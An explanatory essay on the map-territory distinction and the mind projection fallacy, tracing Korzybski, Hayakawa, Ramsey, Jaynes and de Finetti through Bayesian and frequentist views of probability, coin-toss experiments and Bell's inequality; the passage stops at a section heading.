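# The map-territory distinction and the mistake of taking beliefs for direct views of reality

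## Beliefs as maps of the world

The map-territory distinction is the distinction between what a person believes about the world and the world itself. The name comes from the idea that a belief represents the facts roughly as a road map represents a country. The map can be wrong, out of date, or blank in places, while the country stays as it is. For example, a driver who takes a wrong turn on the way to a hotel and does not notice may believe that the hotel is a few miles ahead when it is forty miles behind.

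The example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Skill* (2012), part of a series on clear thinking, which goes through the four combinations of belief and fact. A driver who is on the right road and believes it doesn't need to change anything. A driver who is on the right road but feels lost wastes five minutes asking for directions. One who is lost and knows it asks for directions and drives back. One who is lost but feels fine keeps going and, in Yudkowsky's telling, eventually steers the rental car into the sea. The driver's belief greatly affects what the driver does, but it doesn't change where the hotel is.

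The *map* is a person's beliefs about the world, including how sure the person is of each one. The *territory* is the world itself, whatever anyone thinks of it. Few people would deny this distinction when it is stated plainly, but it is harder to apply to particular features. People say that a coin hidden under a hand has an even chance of being heads, that a face is attractive, and that sugar is sweet. In each case, one can ask whether the feature belongs to the object or to the person who is guessing, admiring or tasting. Someone who gives the wrong answer has mistaken part of the map for part of the territory.

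### Korzybski's cities

Alfred Korzybski (1879–1950) coined the slogan "a map is not the territory". He was a Polish engineer who settled in the United States after the First World War and, as an independent scholar, developed a system he called general semantics. He presented the slogan in a paper to the American Mathematical Society in New Orleans on 28 December 1931. According to the biography *Korzybski* (2015), he expected to write the paper in a few days but needed three weeks, and he sent copies ahead to several mathematicians.

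Korzybski's lecture, *A Non-Aristotelian System and Its Necessity for Rigour in Mathematics and Physics*, is about a dispute over the foundations of mathematics, in which rival schools disagreed about infinity and about whether every statement must be either true or false. Korzybski thought that all the schools made the same mistake about identity, and he traced it to the verb "to be", which has at least four uses in European languages. It is an auxiliary in "Smith is coming", it ascribes a quality in "the apple is red", it asserts existence in "I am", and it identifies one thing with another in "the apple is a fruit". He objected only to the last use, and he used maps to show what goes wrong when people identify a word with a thing.

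Paris, Dresden and Warsaw lie in that order from west to east. Korzybski asked the audience to imagine a map on which the order is Dresden, Paris, Warsaw. The map correctly places both Paris and Dresden west of Warsaw. Its only error is to reverse Paris and Dresden, but that would send a traveller from Paris to Dresden in the wrong direction.

Korzybski then states four propositions in the lecture. First, a map's structure may be similar or dissimilar to that of the territory. Second, where the two are similar, relations on the map also hold on the ground, so if a correct map puts Dresden between Paris and Warsaw, a traveller will find it there. Third, a map is not the territory. Fourth, an ideal map would contain a map of itself, an idea Korzybski took from the philosopher Josiah Royce.

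By "structure" Korzybski meant relations and order. A map of the three cities is correct if its dots run from left to right in the same order as the cities run from west to east. Nothing else about the dots has to match the cities. The dots are made of ink, all the same size, and a few centimetres apart, but this does not make the map false, because nobody who can read a map thinks the cities are like that.

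Korzybski drew a much broader conclusion from the comparison. He argued that because words are not the things they represent, the only possible link between the two is a similarity of structure, and that structure is therefore the only possible "content of knowledge". The lecture reaches this conclusion in a few short numbered statements, with little argument between them, and Korzybski admitted that it was only a sketch. One can doubt the conclusion and still accept the more modest point he put best in his book *Science and Sanity* (1933), that a correct map has a "similar structure to the territory, which accounts for its usefulness".

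In the same year the mathematician Eric Temple Bell, whom Korzybski listed among his influences, used nearly the same comparison in *Numerology*, a popular book against number mysticism. Matthew Edney (2026), in *Maps, Territory, and Self-Reflexivity*, transcribes the two men's passages side by side and suggests that Bell may have been in the room in New Orleans. Bell used the mathematical term isomorphism for likeness of structure. Suppose, in his best example, that each man in a group of different ages is assigned a number, with larger numbers for older men. Anyone can then tell who is older by comparing numbers, because P is older than Q exactly when P's number is greater than Q's. But nobody would infer that P is a number, or that P is "greater than" Q in the way that nine is greater than seven. Only the ordering carries over from the numbers to the men, but numerologists, on Bell's account,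 treat the other properties of numbers as if they carried over too.

Bell also noticed that good maps leave things out on purpose. No map shows every pebble, and a road map and a geological map of the same district can both be correct while having little in common. The omissions are harmless until someone guesses at what is missing. A driver who assumes that the road stays smooth between two marked points may come to a cliff that the mapmaker forgot.

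### What Hayakawa left out

Many people know the slogan through S. I. Hayakawa, a professor of English whose textbook made general semantics readable. Most did not learn it from *Science and Sanity*, which is very long and difficult. Hayakawa's *Language in Action* (1940) ends with a list of rules for readers to remember. The first rule has three parts: a map is not the territory it stands for; a map does not represent all of a territory; and people can go on making maps of maps indefinitely, "with or without relationship to a territory". The rule leaves out Korzybski's propositions about similar structure.

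Edney, a historian of cartography who reread the originals after years of teaching them from memory, regards this as the turning point. Hayakawa's version is tidier than Korzybski's, and later writers quoted it as if it were Korzybski's. Edney finds it in a 1982 article by William Dallmann, a 2014 chapter by Corey Anton, and even Robert Pula's preface to the fifth edition of Korzybski's *Science and Sanity*. Pula lists three premises, none of which mentions structure, and adds that every map is also a map of its maker's assumptions and skills.

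The charge against Hayakawa is somewhat too strong. In an early chapter of *Language in Action*, Hayakawa writes that a map is useless to a traveller unless it shows "the structure of the territory", meaning how places lie in relation to one another, and warns of people who grow up with false maps in their heads. So Hayakawa taught the point, but it is missing from the summary, which spread more widely. Dallmann also leaves structure out of the three premises but mentions it just afterwards.

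Korzybski's full comparison allows for beliefs that get the world right, because a correct map shares structure with its territory. The three cities, for example, are in the same order on the correct map as in Europe. The slogan alone leaves this out, so it can easily lead people to think that every belief is equally remote from the facts, or that every feature of a belief comes from the believer. Korzybski would have rejected both ideas. A feature of the map may also be a feature of the territory, so one has to check each feature separately.

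The slogan also spread through science fiction. A. E. van Vogt based his novel *The World of Null-A*, serialised in a magazine in 1945, on general semantics. Yudkowsky, who read van Vogt when young, later made the phrase a staple of online discussions of rationality. Those discussions combined it with the mathematics of degrees of certainty, which Korzybski's lecture does not cover.

### Degrees of belief

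A person can hold a belief more or less strongly, whereas a paper map either shows a road or does not. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had already combined the ideas of beliefs as maps and beliefs as matters of degree two years before Korzybski's lecture. In 1929, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* (2019), he described a belief as a "map by which we steer" and concluded that the map must be finite, since we cannot steer by one too large to take in. He was also a founder of the view that probabilities measure how strongly a person believes something. *The Next Swan*, an essay on his late work, explains that he took a degree of belief to be the strength of a tendency to act, which need not come with any particular intensity of feeling.

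The modern term for a degree of belief is *credence*, and the convention is to write it as a number from 0 to 1. A person who is 80 per cent confident that it will rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. Bayesian epistemology, the study of how credences should hang together and change, rests on two rules, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* presents in simple steps. One rule is that credences in a complete set of rival possibilities should never be negative and should add up to 1. The other is *conditionalisation*, which governs learning. When a person learns for certain that E is true, and learns nothing else, the credence in every possibility that conflicts with E drops to zero. The person then multiplies the remaining credences by a common factor, so that they again add up to 1. As a formula, for any hypothesis H:

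new credence in H = old credence in H given E = old credence in (H and E) ÷ old credence in E

Suppose the driver on the way to the hotel starts with a credence of 0.8 in being on the right road. The right road probably has a sign for the town within the next ten miles, and the wrong one probably does not. Ten miles later there has been no sign.

| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after ten miles without a sign |
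|---|---|---|
| Right road, sign | 0.70 | 0 |
| Right road, no sign | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Wrong road, sign | 0.05 | 0 |
| Wrong road, no sign | 0.15 | 0.60 |

The two rows with a sign go to zero. The other two, 0.10 and 0.15, add up to 0.25, and dividing each by 0.25 gives 0.40 and 0.60. The driver's credence in being on the right road has halved, from 0.8 to 0.4. The ratio of the two remaining possibilities is still two to three, because the missing sign is not evidence against either. *Conditionalization*, a chapter in a companion to epistemology, describes the idea behind the rule, which is that what people believe after learning something should match what they would have said earlier when supposing it. If asked at the start how likely the right road would be if no sign appeared, this driver should have answered 0.4.

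The road did not change during those ten miles. It either led to the hotel all along or never did. If a passenger with the same starting credences slept through the stretch, the person who stayed awake now has a credence of 0.4, while the passenger's is still 0.8. Neither has miscalculated. Their credences differ because their information differs, so the credences are part of their maps. Philosophers also class credences as representations. Michael Titelbaum's *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief* groups credence with belief, disbelief and certainty as purely representational attitudes, which concern how a person takes the world to be and carry no particular emotion.

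Yudkowsky goes further and holds that only beliefs can be probabilistic, while reality is one way or the other. The car example shows only that one kind of probability, the kind that changes when a passenger wakes up, is part of the map. It doesn't settle whether the territory also contains chances, which is a question about physics and about what the word "chance" means.

### Jaynes finds a name

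The physicist E. T. Jaynes gave the confusion of map with territory its best-known name, the *mind projection fallacy*. His paper *Probability Theory as Logic* (1990) describes how he arrived at it over about forty years.

Jaynes was first troubled by an argument he heard as an undergraduate about the statistics of identical particles, the rules physicists use to count the possible arrangements of electrons or photons. As he remembered it, the argument was that because you and I cannot tell the particles apart, they behave differently than they would if we could. This seemed to give human beings a power over matter. A few years later, as a graduate student at Berkeley, he heard J. Robert Oppenheimer present the same reasoning as a deep insight, along with a dozen similar arguments, and was too much in awe to object. He then found that probability textbooks described "stochastic processes"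 and "disorder" as though being random were a property like mass or length. He tried philosophy for a while and thought it was worse. During a quiet year at St John's College, Cambridge, he began some new lines of thought, and late in 1987 he saw that all these things had troubled him for the same reason. Jaynes thought it had taken him so long because the problem had no name, and people reason clearly only about what they have symbols for.

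The story is a good guide to what Jaynes meant, but his opening example is weaker than he thought, because the fallacy lay in the wording he heard and the physics doesn't depend on that wording. A physicist can say that swapping two identical particles does not produce a new state of the system, without mentioning anyone's ability to tell them apart. That is a claim about the particles, and experiments can provide evidence for or against it.

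Jaynes distinguished two forms of the error. In one, a person mistakes a product of their own imagination for a real property of nature. His example is the gods of the ancient world. People knew their own wills but did not know what causes storms, so they supposed that a will was behind the weather. Jaynes considered imagining hidden causes the highest kind of scientific creativity. But a scientist treats the imagined cause as a guess and is ready to discard it if it fails a test, while someone who makes this error accepts it without testing it.

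In the other form, a person mistakes their own ignorance for indeterminacy in nature. They reason that because they cannot find out what decides the outcome, nothing decides it. Jaynes accused both the standard interpretation of quantum theory and much of statistics of this mistake. LessWrong, the site where Yudkowsky's essays appeared, has a reference entry on the fallacy with a comparison that fits this form well. A traveller who reaches an unsurveyed district, left blank on the map, does not find a vast white space there.

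Projecting imagination adds something to the territory that is not there, while projecting ignorance removes something that may be. Neither error quite describes a person who calls sugar sweet, since that person is not making anything up and need not be ignorant of anything. The looser definition in the LessWrong entry covers such cases. It says the fallacy is to reason as if the world must be made of the same sorts of elements as one's model of it. Charles Taliaferro's *Mind Projection* (2018), a short chapter in a handbook of bad arguments, gives a similarly broad definition: reasoning that the world has features which we wrongly project on to it. The word "wrongly" matters because people constantly ascribe features to objects and are often right, so calling an ascription a projection requires evidence that it is mistaken.

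### Three questions to ask of any feature

What feature does the person think the object has? Does that feature change when only the observer changes? What remains in the object when there is no observer?

A trivial case shows how the questions work. The driver, now on the correct road, says that the hotel is on the left. For a driver coming the other way, the same hotel is on the right, so being on the left changes when only the observer changes. If both drivers were gone, the hotel would still stand on the north side of the road. Being on the left is therefore not a property that the hotel has by itself, but it is not a figment of the driver's mind either, and the driver commits no fallacy by mentioning it. "On the left" describes where the hotel is in relation to someone travelling in a given direction. The description is true or false, and a driver who gets it wrong will miss the entrance.

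For this reason, a feature's changing with the observer does not settle where it belongs. It may be a relation between the observer and the object, as leftness is. It may also be wholly in the object, with one of the observers badly placed to detect it. A person with a heavy cold does not smell the gas in a kitchen, but the gas is still there. Agreement between observers does not settle the matter either. If everyone in a car has slept through the last ten miles, they may all share a credence of 0.8, but their agreement is not evidence about the road.

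## A coin that has landed but has not been seen

Suppose a stranger hands someone a coin and says that it is biased, but not which way or how strongly. The person flips the coin and covers it with a hand before seeing how it landed. What probability should the person give to heads? Yudkowsky uses this case in *Probability is in the Mind*, on the website Read the Sequences, to introduce the long dispute between the frequentist and Bayesian schools of statistics.

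Frequentists define a probability as the proportion of trials in which an outcome would occur if the trials went on forever. A biased coin doesn't land heads half the time in the long run, so on this definition its probability of heads could be 0.3, 0.8 or any other value except 0.5. Bayesians use "probability" to mean a credence, and they answer 0.5 because the person has no information that favours heads or tails, even though the coin under the hand already shows one of them.

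The Bayesian answer takes the bias into account. Suppose the coin lands on its favoured side 80 per cent of the time, and the person has a credence of 0.5 that the favoured side is heads. Their credence that the coin has landed heads is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.5. The strength of the bias doesn't affect this result, because the person considers it equally likely to favour either side. But their state of mind differs from that of someone who knows the coin is fair, because seeing this toss changes what they expect from the next one. If the hand lifts and the coin shows heads, their credence that it favours heads rises to 0.8, and their credence in heads on the next toss rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. With a coin known to be fair, it would stay at 0.5.

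Part of the disagreement is about the word "probability". *Honesty in Inference* (American Scientist, 2004), a review of Jaynes's posthumous textbook, repeats his two readings of the sentence "When I toss a coin, the probability for heads is one-half". It can mean that the speaker has no reason to expect heads rather than tails, or that heads will come up about half the time in a long series of tosses. For the covered coin, the first reading is true and the second is false, and a frequentist and a Bayesian could agree on both.

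They have also disagreed about a more substantial question, whether a single event that has already happened can have a probability between 0 and 1. In Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*, the statistician David Spiegelhalter describes a demonstration in which he asks people for the probability that a coin will come up heads, and they happily say "50–50". He then flips it, peeks, covers it and asks for their probability now. Most people hesitate, then grudgingly give the same answer. Nothing random remains to happen, so the number can now only describe what they don't know. Sometimes he uses a two-headed coin to show people that even their first answer depended on trusting him.

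Jerzy Neyman, who introduced confidence intervals in 1937, shared this hesitation. A confidence interval is a range calculated from a sample by a method that captures the true value in, say, 95 per cent of samples. Neyman held that a particular interval, once calculated, either contains the true value or does not, and that the 95 per cent applies only to the method. Lee (2026), in *Either a Confidence Interval Covers, or It Doesn't (Or Does It?)*, shows how this rule would limit a doctor. In Lee's example, 10 per cent of patients have flu, and a test detects 75 per cent of cases and wrongly flags 2 per cent of people without flu. Of 1,000 patients, 75 with flu and 18 without it will test positive, so a patient with a positive test has an 81 per cent probability of flu. Under Neyman's rule, the doctor could not apply this figure to a particular patient, who either has flu or doesn't.

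Lee's remedy for frequentists is to use the information one actually has. The same statistical model gives 81 per cent given only the test result, and 0 or 100 per cent given the patient's true condition as well. A companion paper, *Confidence as Forecast* (2026), accepts that confidence is then relative to what the statistician knows, but insists that it is still a frequentist notion. This concedes a lot to the Bayesian side, because a doctor with a better test should give a different number for the same patient.

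### The four cards

One of Yudkowsky's puzzles uses four cards: the ace of spades, the ace of hearts, the two of spades and the two of hearts. A player draws two at random and looks at them. An opponent may ask one question, which the player answers truthfully. The six possible hands are equally likely.

| Hand | At least one ace? | The ace of spades? |
|---|---|---|
| Ace of spades, ace of hearts | Yes | Yes |
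| Ace of spades, two of spades | Yes | Yes |
| Ace of spades, two of hearts | Yes | Yes |
| Ace of hearts, two of spades | Yes | No |
| Ace of hearts, two of hearts | Yes | No |
| Two of spades, two of hearts | No | No |

If the opponent asks "Do you have at least one ace?" and hears "yes", five hands remain and one of them is a pair of aces, so the probability of a pair is 1/5. If the opponent asks "Do you have the ace of spades?" and hears "yes", three hands remain and the probability of a pair is 1/3. It is also 1/3 after a "yes" to the ace of hearts, by the same reasoning.

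All the calculations are correct, but the answers seem to contradict each other. A player with at least one ace must have the ace of spades or the ace of hearts. The probability of a pair is 1/3 if the player has the ace of spades and 1/3 if the player has the ace of hearts, so it seems it should be 1/3 as soon as the opponent hears of any ace.

The two probabilities would conflict if probability were a property of the cards, as weight is. Yudkowsky compares this to saying that every green apple weighs a pound and every red apple weighs a pound, but every apple that is green or red weighs half a pound. Weights can't behave that way, but probabilities can, because they depend on which hands the answer has ruled out. Before the player speaks, the opponent should expect a "yes" to the question about any ace with probability 5/6, and that answer rules out only one of the six possible hands. A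 "yes" about the ace of spades has a probability of only 1/2 and rules out three. The pair of aces is therefore one of five remaining hands after the first answer and one of three after the second.

The argument that seemed to prove 1/3 goes wrong when it splits the hands with an ace into those with the ace of spades and those with the ace of hearts, because this counts the pair of aces twice. Changing the game can remove the overlap. Suppose that the player, after saying "yes" to "at least one ace", turns an ace face up, choosing at random if there are two, and it is the ace of spades. A player with both aces would have shown the ace of spades only half the time, so that hand now counts half as much as each of the two other hands with the ace of spades. The probability of a pair is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 1 + 1), which is still 1/5. The opponent now knows that the player has the ace of spades, and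 1/5 is right. For an opponent who had asked about that card by name, 1/3 was right, even though the player may hold the same two cards in both games.

### Reasoning backwards

The cards show that a probability can change when nobody touches the objects. Jaynes made the related point that learning one thing can change the probability of another even when the first has no physical influence on the second, though people easily assume otherwise. If an urn holds one red ball and one white ball, and the second ball drawn is red, then the first was white, even though the second draw had no effect on the first.

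Jaynes also considers counts, such as the clicks of a detector, that arrive at a steady average rate. Someone who knows the rate is 2 a minute should expect 10 counts in the first five minutes. If only 6 arrive, they should still expect 10 in the next five minutes, because when the rate is known, the count in one period doesn't help predict the count in another.

Now suppose the person did not watch, and learns afterwards that the detector recorded 12 counts in ten minutes. How many came in the first five? The best estimate is no longer 10. It is 12 × 5/10, or 6, and the rate of 2 a minute has dropped out of the calculation. If the rate had been 1 a minute or 3 a minute, the answer would be the same. The rate helps a person to guess how many counts there will be, but here the person knows the total and wants to know only when they fell. With a steady rate, each count was as likely to fall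 in the first half as in the second. For n counts out of a total of N, in a part of the period that makes up a fraction f of the whole, Jaynes's formula is:

probability of n = [N! ÷ (n! × (N − n)!)] × fⁿ × (1 − f)ᴺ⁻ⁿ

The distribution does not depend on the rate. With N = 12 and f = 1/2, the count in the first half is distributed like the number of heads in twelve tosses of a fair coin. The probability of 10 or more counts in that half, enough to match or exceed the original forecast, is now under 2 per cent.

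The later counts did not cause the earlier ones. If anything physical did, it was whatever sets the rate. Yet the estimate depends on the total, which includes the later counts, and not on the rate. Logical dependence, in which one piece of information is relevant to another, can therefore run opposite to causation.

The example doesn't count against the whole idea of physical probability, though Jaynes wanted it to. It assumes a rate of 2 a minute, which could be a physical feature of whatever the detector is measuring. A frequentist also gets 6, by averaging over many ten-minute runs that each contain 12 counts. Jaynes expected such a reply and complained that it concerns the long run, when the person wants to know about this run.

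### What happens to a tossed coin

A coin in the air obeys ordinary mechanics, and its speed and spin as it leaves the thumb largely decide how it will land. When Yudkowsky first posted *Probability is in the Mind*, a reader objected that a fair die surely has an "actual" probability of 1/6 for each face. Another reader replied with a picture from Jaynes, a chart with a point for every combination of speed, spin and position a coin could have at launch. Each point is black if the coin would land heads and white if it would land tails. The black and white regions are so finely mixed that a tiny change of speed crosses many boundaries. Someone who can measure the launch only roughly sees grey, and the shade of grey is their probability of heads.

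Every point on this chart is either black or white, so an observer who saw the toss more clearly would give a different answer. Yudkowsky imagines a robot with excellent eyesight that watches a coin-flipping machine and predicts the result with 90 per cent accuracy. The robot and a human bystander have different credences about the same toss, and both may be reasoning well. But mechanics determines the proportion of black to white in any region of the chart, whether or not anyone draws it. One can therefore ask whether the split is exactly even for the tosses that people actually make.

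The chance that a tossed coin lands with its starting side up is slightly more than half. Science News reports that the mathematician Joseph Keller proved in 1986 that a toss is fair if the coin spins perfectly around a horizontal axis through its centre. People rarely toss a coin that way. In 2007 Persi Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery published a model in which the coin wobbles, so that its axis of rotation changes direction during the flight. According to the model, a wobbling coin spends slightly more time with its starting side up and should land that way about 51 per cent of the time. *Why a Flipped Coin Favors the Side It Started On* (Bayesian Spectacles, 2026) explains the bias geometrically. If an arrow stuck straight out of the face that starts on top, its direction would trace a circle as the coin wobbled, and the circle would usually lie more in the upper half of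 the possible directions than in the lower.

The 2007 paper estimated that detecting an effect this small would take about 250,000 tosses, according to Bayesian Spectacles' *Why Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Side They Started*. *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023) reports 350,757 tosses. Forty-eight people filmed themselves tossing coins of 44 kinds, some at "marathons" of up to twelve hours. They worked in runs of about a hundred tosses and caught the coin in the hand. They picked the first starting side at random and started each later toss with whichever side had just landed up.

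The coins landed on their starting side 178,079 times, or 50.8 per cent, give or take about 0.2 percentage points. They landed heads 175,421 times, or 50.0 per cent. Individual tossers' same-side rates ranged from 48.7 to 60.1 per cent. The same-side bias also faded with practice, and Bartoš and colleagues suggest that about 10,000 flips may be enough to remove nearly all of it, though tiredness or boredom could also explain the decline. The experiment's main weakness is that the tossers knew which result the model predicted. Some might have managed to produce it, although this would take considerable skill. Leaving out the four tossers with the highest rates lowers the overall same-side rate only to 50.6 per cent.

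### What the frequency belongs to

A figure supported by hundreds of thousands of coin flips would stay the same if every spectator left the room, so it is not a fact about anyone's ignorance. What is it a property of?

The frequency of heads isn't a property of the coin alone. The 44 kinds of coin landed heads at almost the same rate, and the physics suggests that a coin tossed and caught in the hand is almost impossible to bias without bending it. The "biased coin" of the thought experiment must therefore be an unusual coin, such as one with two heads, or an ordinary coin tossed in an unusual way. The same-side rate isn't a property of the tosser alone either, since it changes as the tosser improves. Heads came up 50.0 per cent of the time partly because tosses began about equally often with each side up. In an earlier experiment, Janet Larwood began 20,000 tosses heads up and got 10,231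 heads, or 51.2 per cent.

The frequency of heads is a property of the whole set-up: the coin, the tosser's technique, the catch and the way of choosing the starting side. Someone has to decide what counts as the same set-up. If the description includes only "a person tosses a coin", heads come up half the time. If it adds that the coin starts heads up, they come up slightly more often. If it specified the exact speed and spin of one launch, every toss that repeated that launch precisely would land the same way. Philosophers call the choice among such descriptions the reference class problem. Once someone has chosen a description, its frequency is a fact about the territory.

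The remark that a coin has an even chance of heads makes sense as a roughly accurate report of how tosses turn out. The mistake is to apply that number to the particular coin under the hand, as though the coin were half heads.

### The frequentist's reply

A competent frequentist avoids this mistake and solves the card puzzle easily. In 600 deals, about 500 hands will have at least one ace, and about 100 of those, or 1/5, will have both. About 300 hands will have the ace of spades, and the same 100, or 1/3 of these, will have both. The frequentist treats the probability as a property of a long series of deals, not of the player's cards, so only people who think carelessly about probability get the puzzle wrong.

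Frequentists can even accept 0.5 for the covered coin if someone tells them where it came from. If the stranger took it from a bag where half the coins favour heads and half favour tails, with equally strong biases, then half of all first tosses from that bag will be heads. But Yudkowsky's story has no bag, and the stranger says only that the coin is biased. The Bayesian argues that swapping the words "heads" and "tails" would not change what anyone knows, so the two must get equal credence. A strict frequentist has no series of trials for the number to describe. The real disagreement is about whether symmetry in what a person knows can justify a probability without a frequency to base it on.

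Yudkowsky's Bayesian adds that people whose numbers break the laws of probability will make stupid bets. This refers to the Dutch book argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* explains. The argument treats a person's credence in an event as the price at which they would buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in heads and 0.6 in tails would pay 1.20 for bets on both, which together always return 1, and so lose 0.20 whatever happened. Frank Ramsey and others showed that anyone who breaks the laws is open to such a loss, and a later theorem shows that following the laws prevents it.

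The argument has gaps, since people may refuse to bet, or may ask more to sell a bet than they would pay to buy it. More importantly for the covered coin, credences of 0.9 in heads and 0.1 in tails also add up to 1 and are just as safe from a Dutch book. The argument rules out inconsistent credences, but only the coin's symmetry singles out 0.5. The appeal to symmetry is hard to resist for a coin, but more complicated cases can have several symmetries that no single assignment of probabilities can respect.

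### De Finetti's denial

The Italian actuary Bruno de Finetti held an extreme form of the Bayesian position. In the 1974 preface to his *Theory of Probability*, he wrote in capitals that "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST". He compared belief in objective probability to belief in the cosmic ether, or in fairies and witches. Bayesian Spectacles' *Probability Does Not Exist (Part III)* reproduces the opening of the preface with comments.

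Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST”*, points out that de Finetti was denying that probability is a property of things, as mass is. He was not rejecting probability theory, to which he had given his career. For him, all probabilities expressed someone's uncertainty, which could be about anything, including the future, a forgotten past, or something a person could work out but hasn't, such as the 2,001st digit of π. Not all Bayesians would go so far. Harold Jeffreys, another founder of the modern Bayesian school, denied that the 10,000th digit of *e* has a probability of 0.1 of being a 5, since mathematics already determines the digit. But mechanics also determines how a coin has landed, and nobody thinks this rules out a credence of 0.5 before anyone sees it.

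People talk sensibly about a coin's unknown bias, which sounds like an objective probability. This is an obvious difficulty for de Finetti, who answered it with a theorem in 1931. Suppose a person's credence in any sequence of tosses, however long, depends only on how many heads it contains and not on their order. That person's credences must match those of someone who believes the coin has a fixed but unknown chance of heads and spreads credence over its possible values. For example, the person at the start of this section gives a credence of 0.16 to heads then tails and the same to tails then heads, and gives 0.34 to heads twice and the same to tails twice. One can derive these numbers from an 80 per cent bias towards an unknown side, or start from the numbers and never mention a bias.

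Spiegelhalter concludes that outside quantum physics probability probably doesn't exist, but that it is often useful to act as if it did. He makes a partial exception for dice, roulette wheels and similar devices, because their long-run behaviour is predictable enough that it is reasonable to speak of "the" probability. Andrew Gelman, another statistician, objects in *Why probability probably doesn’t exist* (2025) that the same is true of straight lines and angles, which are also parts of mathematical models rather than physical objects. One of his readers noticed that a triangle drawn on the ground has the same angles before and after someone measures it, whereas the probability that the Seattle Mariners won last night goes from 0.54 to 1 when a fan reads the score.

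De Finetti's theorem shows that a Bayesian can reason about coins without believing in objective chance, but it doesn't rule out objective chance. The regularity in the 350,757 flips is real, and de Finetti would have to take it into account even if he called it a frequency rather than a probability. We can't learn from coins whether atoms have chances that would remain however completely we described the atoms.

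### Why some credences are better than others

Jaynes thought that two people with the same information should have the same credences, even though credences are in the mind. In a passage that American Scientist quotes, he allowed that probabilities are subjective because they represent human information, but called them "completely 'objective'" in another sense, since the information determines them regardless of the person's hopes or personality. De Finetti required only that each person's credences be consistent with one another. Jaynes's requirement seems right for the covered coin and the four cards, where it is clear what the information is and what follows from it. It is much less clear that everything a juror has heard in a long trial determines a single correct credence.

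Even on de Finetti's more permissive view, events can show that a person judges probabilities badly. Spiegelhalter remarks that he would be a poor judge of probabilities if he were 99.9 per cent certain that he could fly off his roof. One can also compare credences with results over many occasions and score them by exact rules. A person who has seen which side of a coin started up, and who knows about the wobble, has a better credence than someone who says 0.5. The difference is worth about 19 dollars over a thousand one-dollar bets, according to Bartoš and colleagues.

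Mistakes lose money faster in the card game. Suppose the opponent hears "yes" to "at least one ace", wrongly puts the chance of a pair of aces at 1/3, and so pays 33 cents each time for a bet that returns a dollar on a pair. Over 500 such hands, the opponent will spend 165 dollars and win back about 100.

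## Quantum measurements and chance in nature

Quantum mechanics, the theory of atoms, electrons and light, usually predicts only probabilities. A physicist can calculate that an atom of carbon-11 has an even chance of decaying in the next twenty minutes or so, but the theory doesn't give the moment when it will decay. A closer look at how a coin is tossed would improve a prediction of how it lands. According to the Copenhagen interpretation, the traditional reading of quantum mechanics that goes back to Niels Bohr, a closer look at the atom wouldn't help, because nothing about it determines when it will decay.

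Jaynes considered this a plain case of projected ignorance. Physicists use a system's quantum state, written ψ, to calculate the probabilities of measurement results. Jaynes complained that the Copenhagen school treats whatever ψ leaves open as undetermined in nature too. He argued that "no experiment could possibly demonstrate that no cause exists". An experimenter can only report finding no cause, and that report is weak evidence if the theory discouraged anyone from looking. He added that a programmer could write a hundred deterministic programs whose output looks just like the random clicks of a detector, and someone who saw only the output would have almost no chance of discovering the rule behind it.

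Jaynes (1989), in *Clearing Up Mysteries*, proposed that the laws of physics should describe what causes what, and that probability theory should describe what people can infer. He wrote that the Copenhagen interpretation scrambles the two into a "nasty omelette". He was milder about Bohr himself. He thought Bohr was always discussing our information about nature while Einstein was discussing nature, so both could be right.

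Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen had argued in 1935 that quantum theory is incomplete. In their example, two particles interact and fly apart. By measuring one, an experimenter can predict with certainty what the same measurement on the other will show. If the first measurement can't affect the distant particle, that particle must have had the measured property all along, although ψ doesn't include it. Potvin's *Influence and Inference in Bell's Theorem* discusses a similar case, in which a pair of gloves is split between two boxes. Someone who opens one box and finds the left glove knows at once that the other box holds the right one, though nothing has travelled between them. If particles were like gloves, ψ would be an incomplete map of them, as Jaynes believed. In 1964 the physicist John Bell found a way to test whether particles are like this.

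### Four answers fixed in advance

Alice and Bob, in distant laboratories, each receive one particle from a pair. Each tosses a coin to choose between two settings of a detector, such as two directions for a magnet, and the detector gives a result of +1 or −1. They repeat this with many pairs. Afterwards they multiply the two results for each pair, which gives +1 if the results match and −1 if they differ, and average the products for each of the four combinations of settings.

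Suppose that hidden causes fix the results in advance. Each pair then carries four answers: A and A′ for Alice's two settings, and B and B′ for Bob's. Alice and Bob read only one answer each. If no influence travels faster than light, Bob's answers can't depend on the setting Alice has just chosen. The statistician Richard Gill (2012), in *Statistics, Causality and Bell's Theorem*, needs only a line of algebra from here:

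AB + AB′ + A′B − A′B′ = A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′)

B and B′ are either equal, which makes the second bracket 0 and the first +2 or −2, or opposite, which makes the first bracket 0 and the second +2 or −2. The expression is therefore +2 or −2 for every pair, and its average over many pairs can't exceed 2. Alice and Bob never see all four answers for one pair, but the coin tosses give them a random sample of each product, so the combination of their four averages should obey the same limit, apart from sampling error. Physicists call this combined figure S. The rule that S is at most 2 is the CHSH inequality, named after John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt, who published it in 1969.

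Quantum mechanics predicts a larger value for certain pairs, which physicists call entangled. For one such kind of pair, the average product is −cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two magnets. Gill chooses these directions:

| Alice's magnet | Bob's magnet | Angle between them | Average product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 225° | 135° | +0.707 |
| 0° | 135° | 135° | +0.707 |
| 90° | 225° | 135° | +0.707 |
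| 90° | 135° | 45° | −0.707 |

Adding the first three averages and subtracting the fourth gives 2√2, or about 2.83. In an equivalent game, Alice and Bob win if their results agree under the first three combinations and disagree under the fourth. No list of four fixed answers can win under all four combinations, so particles with fixed answers win at most 75 per cent of the time. Entangled particles win about 85 per cent of the time.

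### Closing the loopholes

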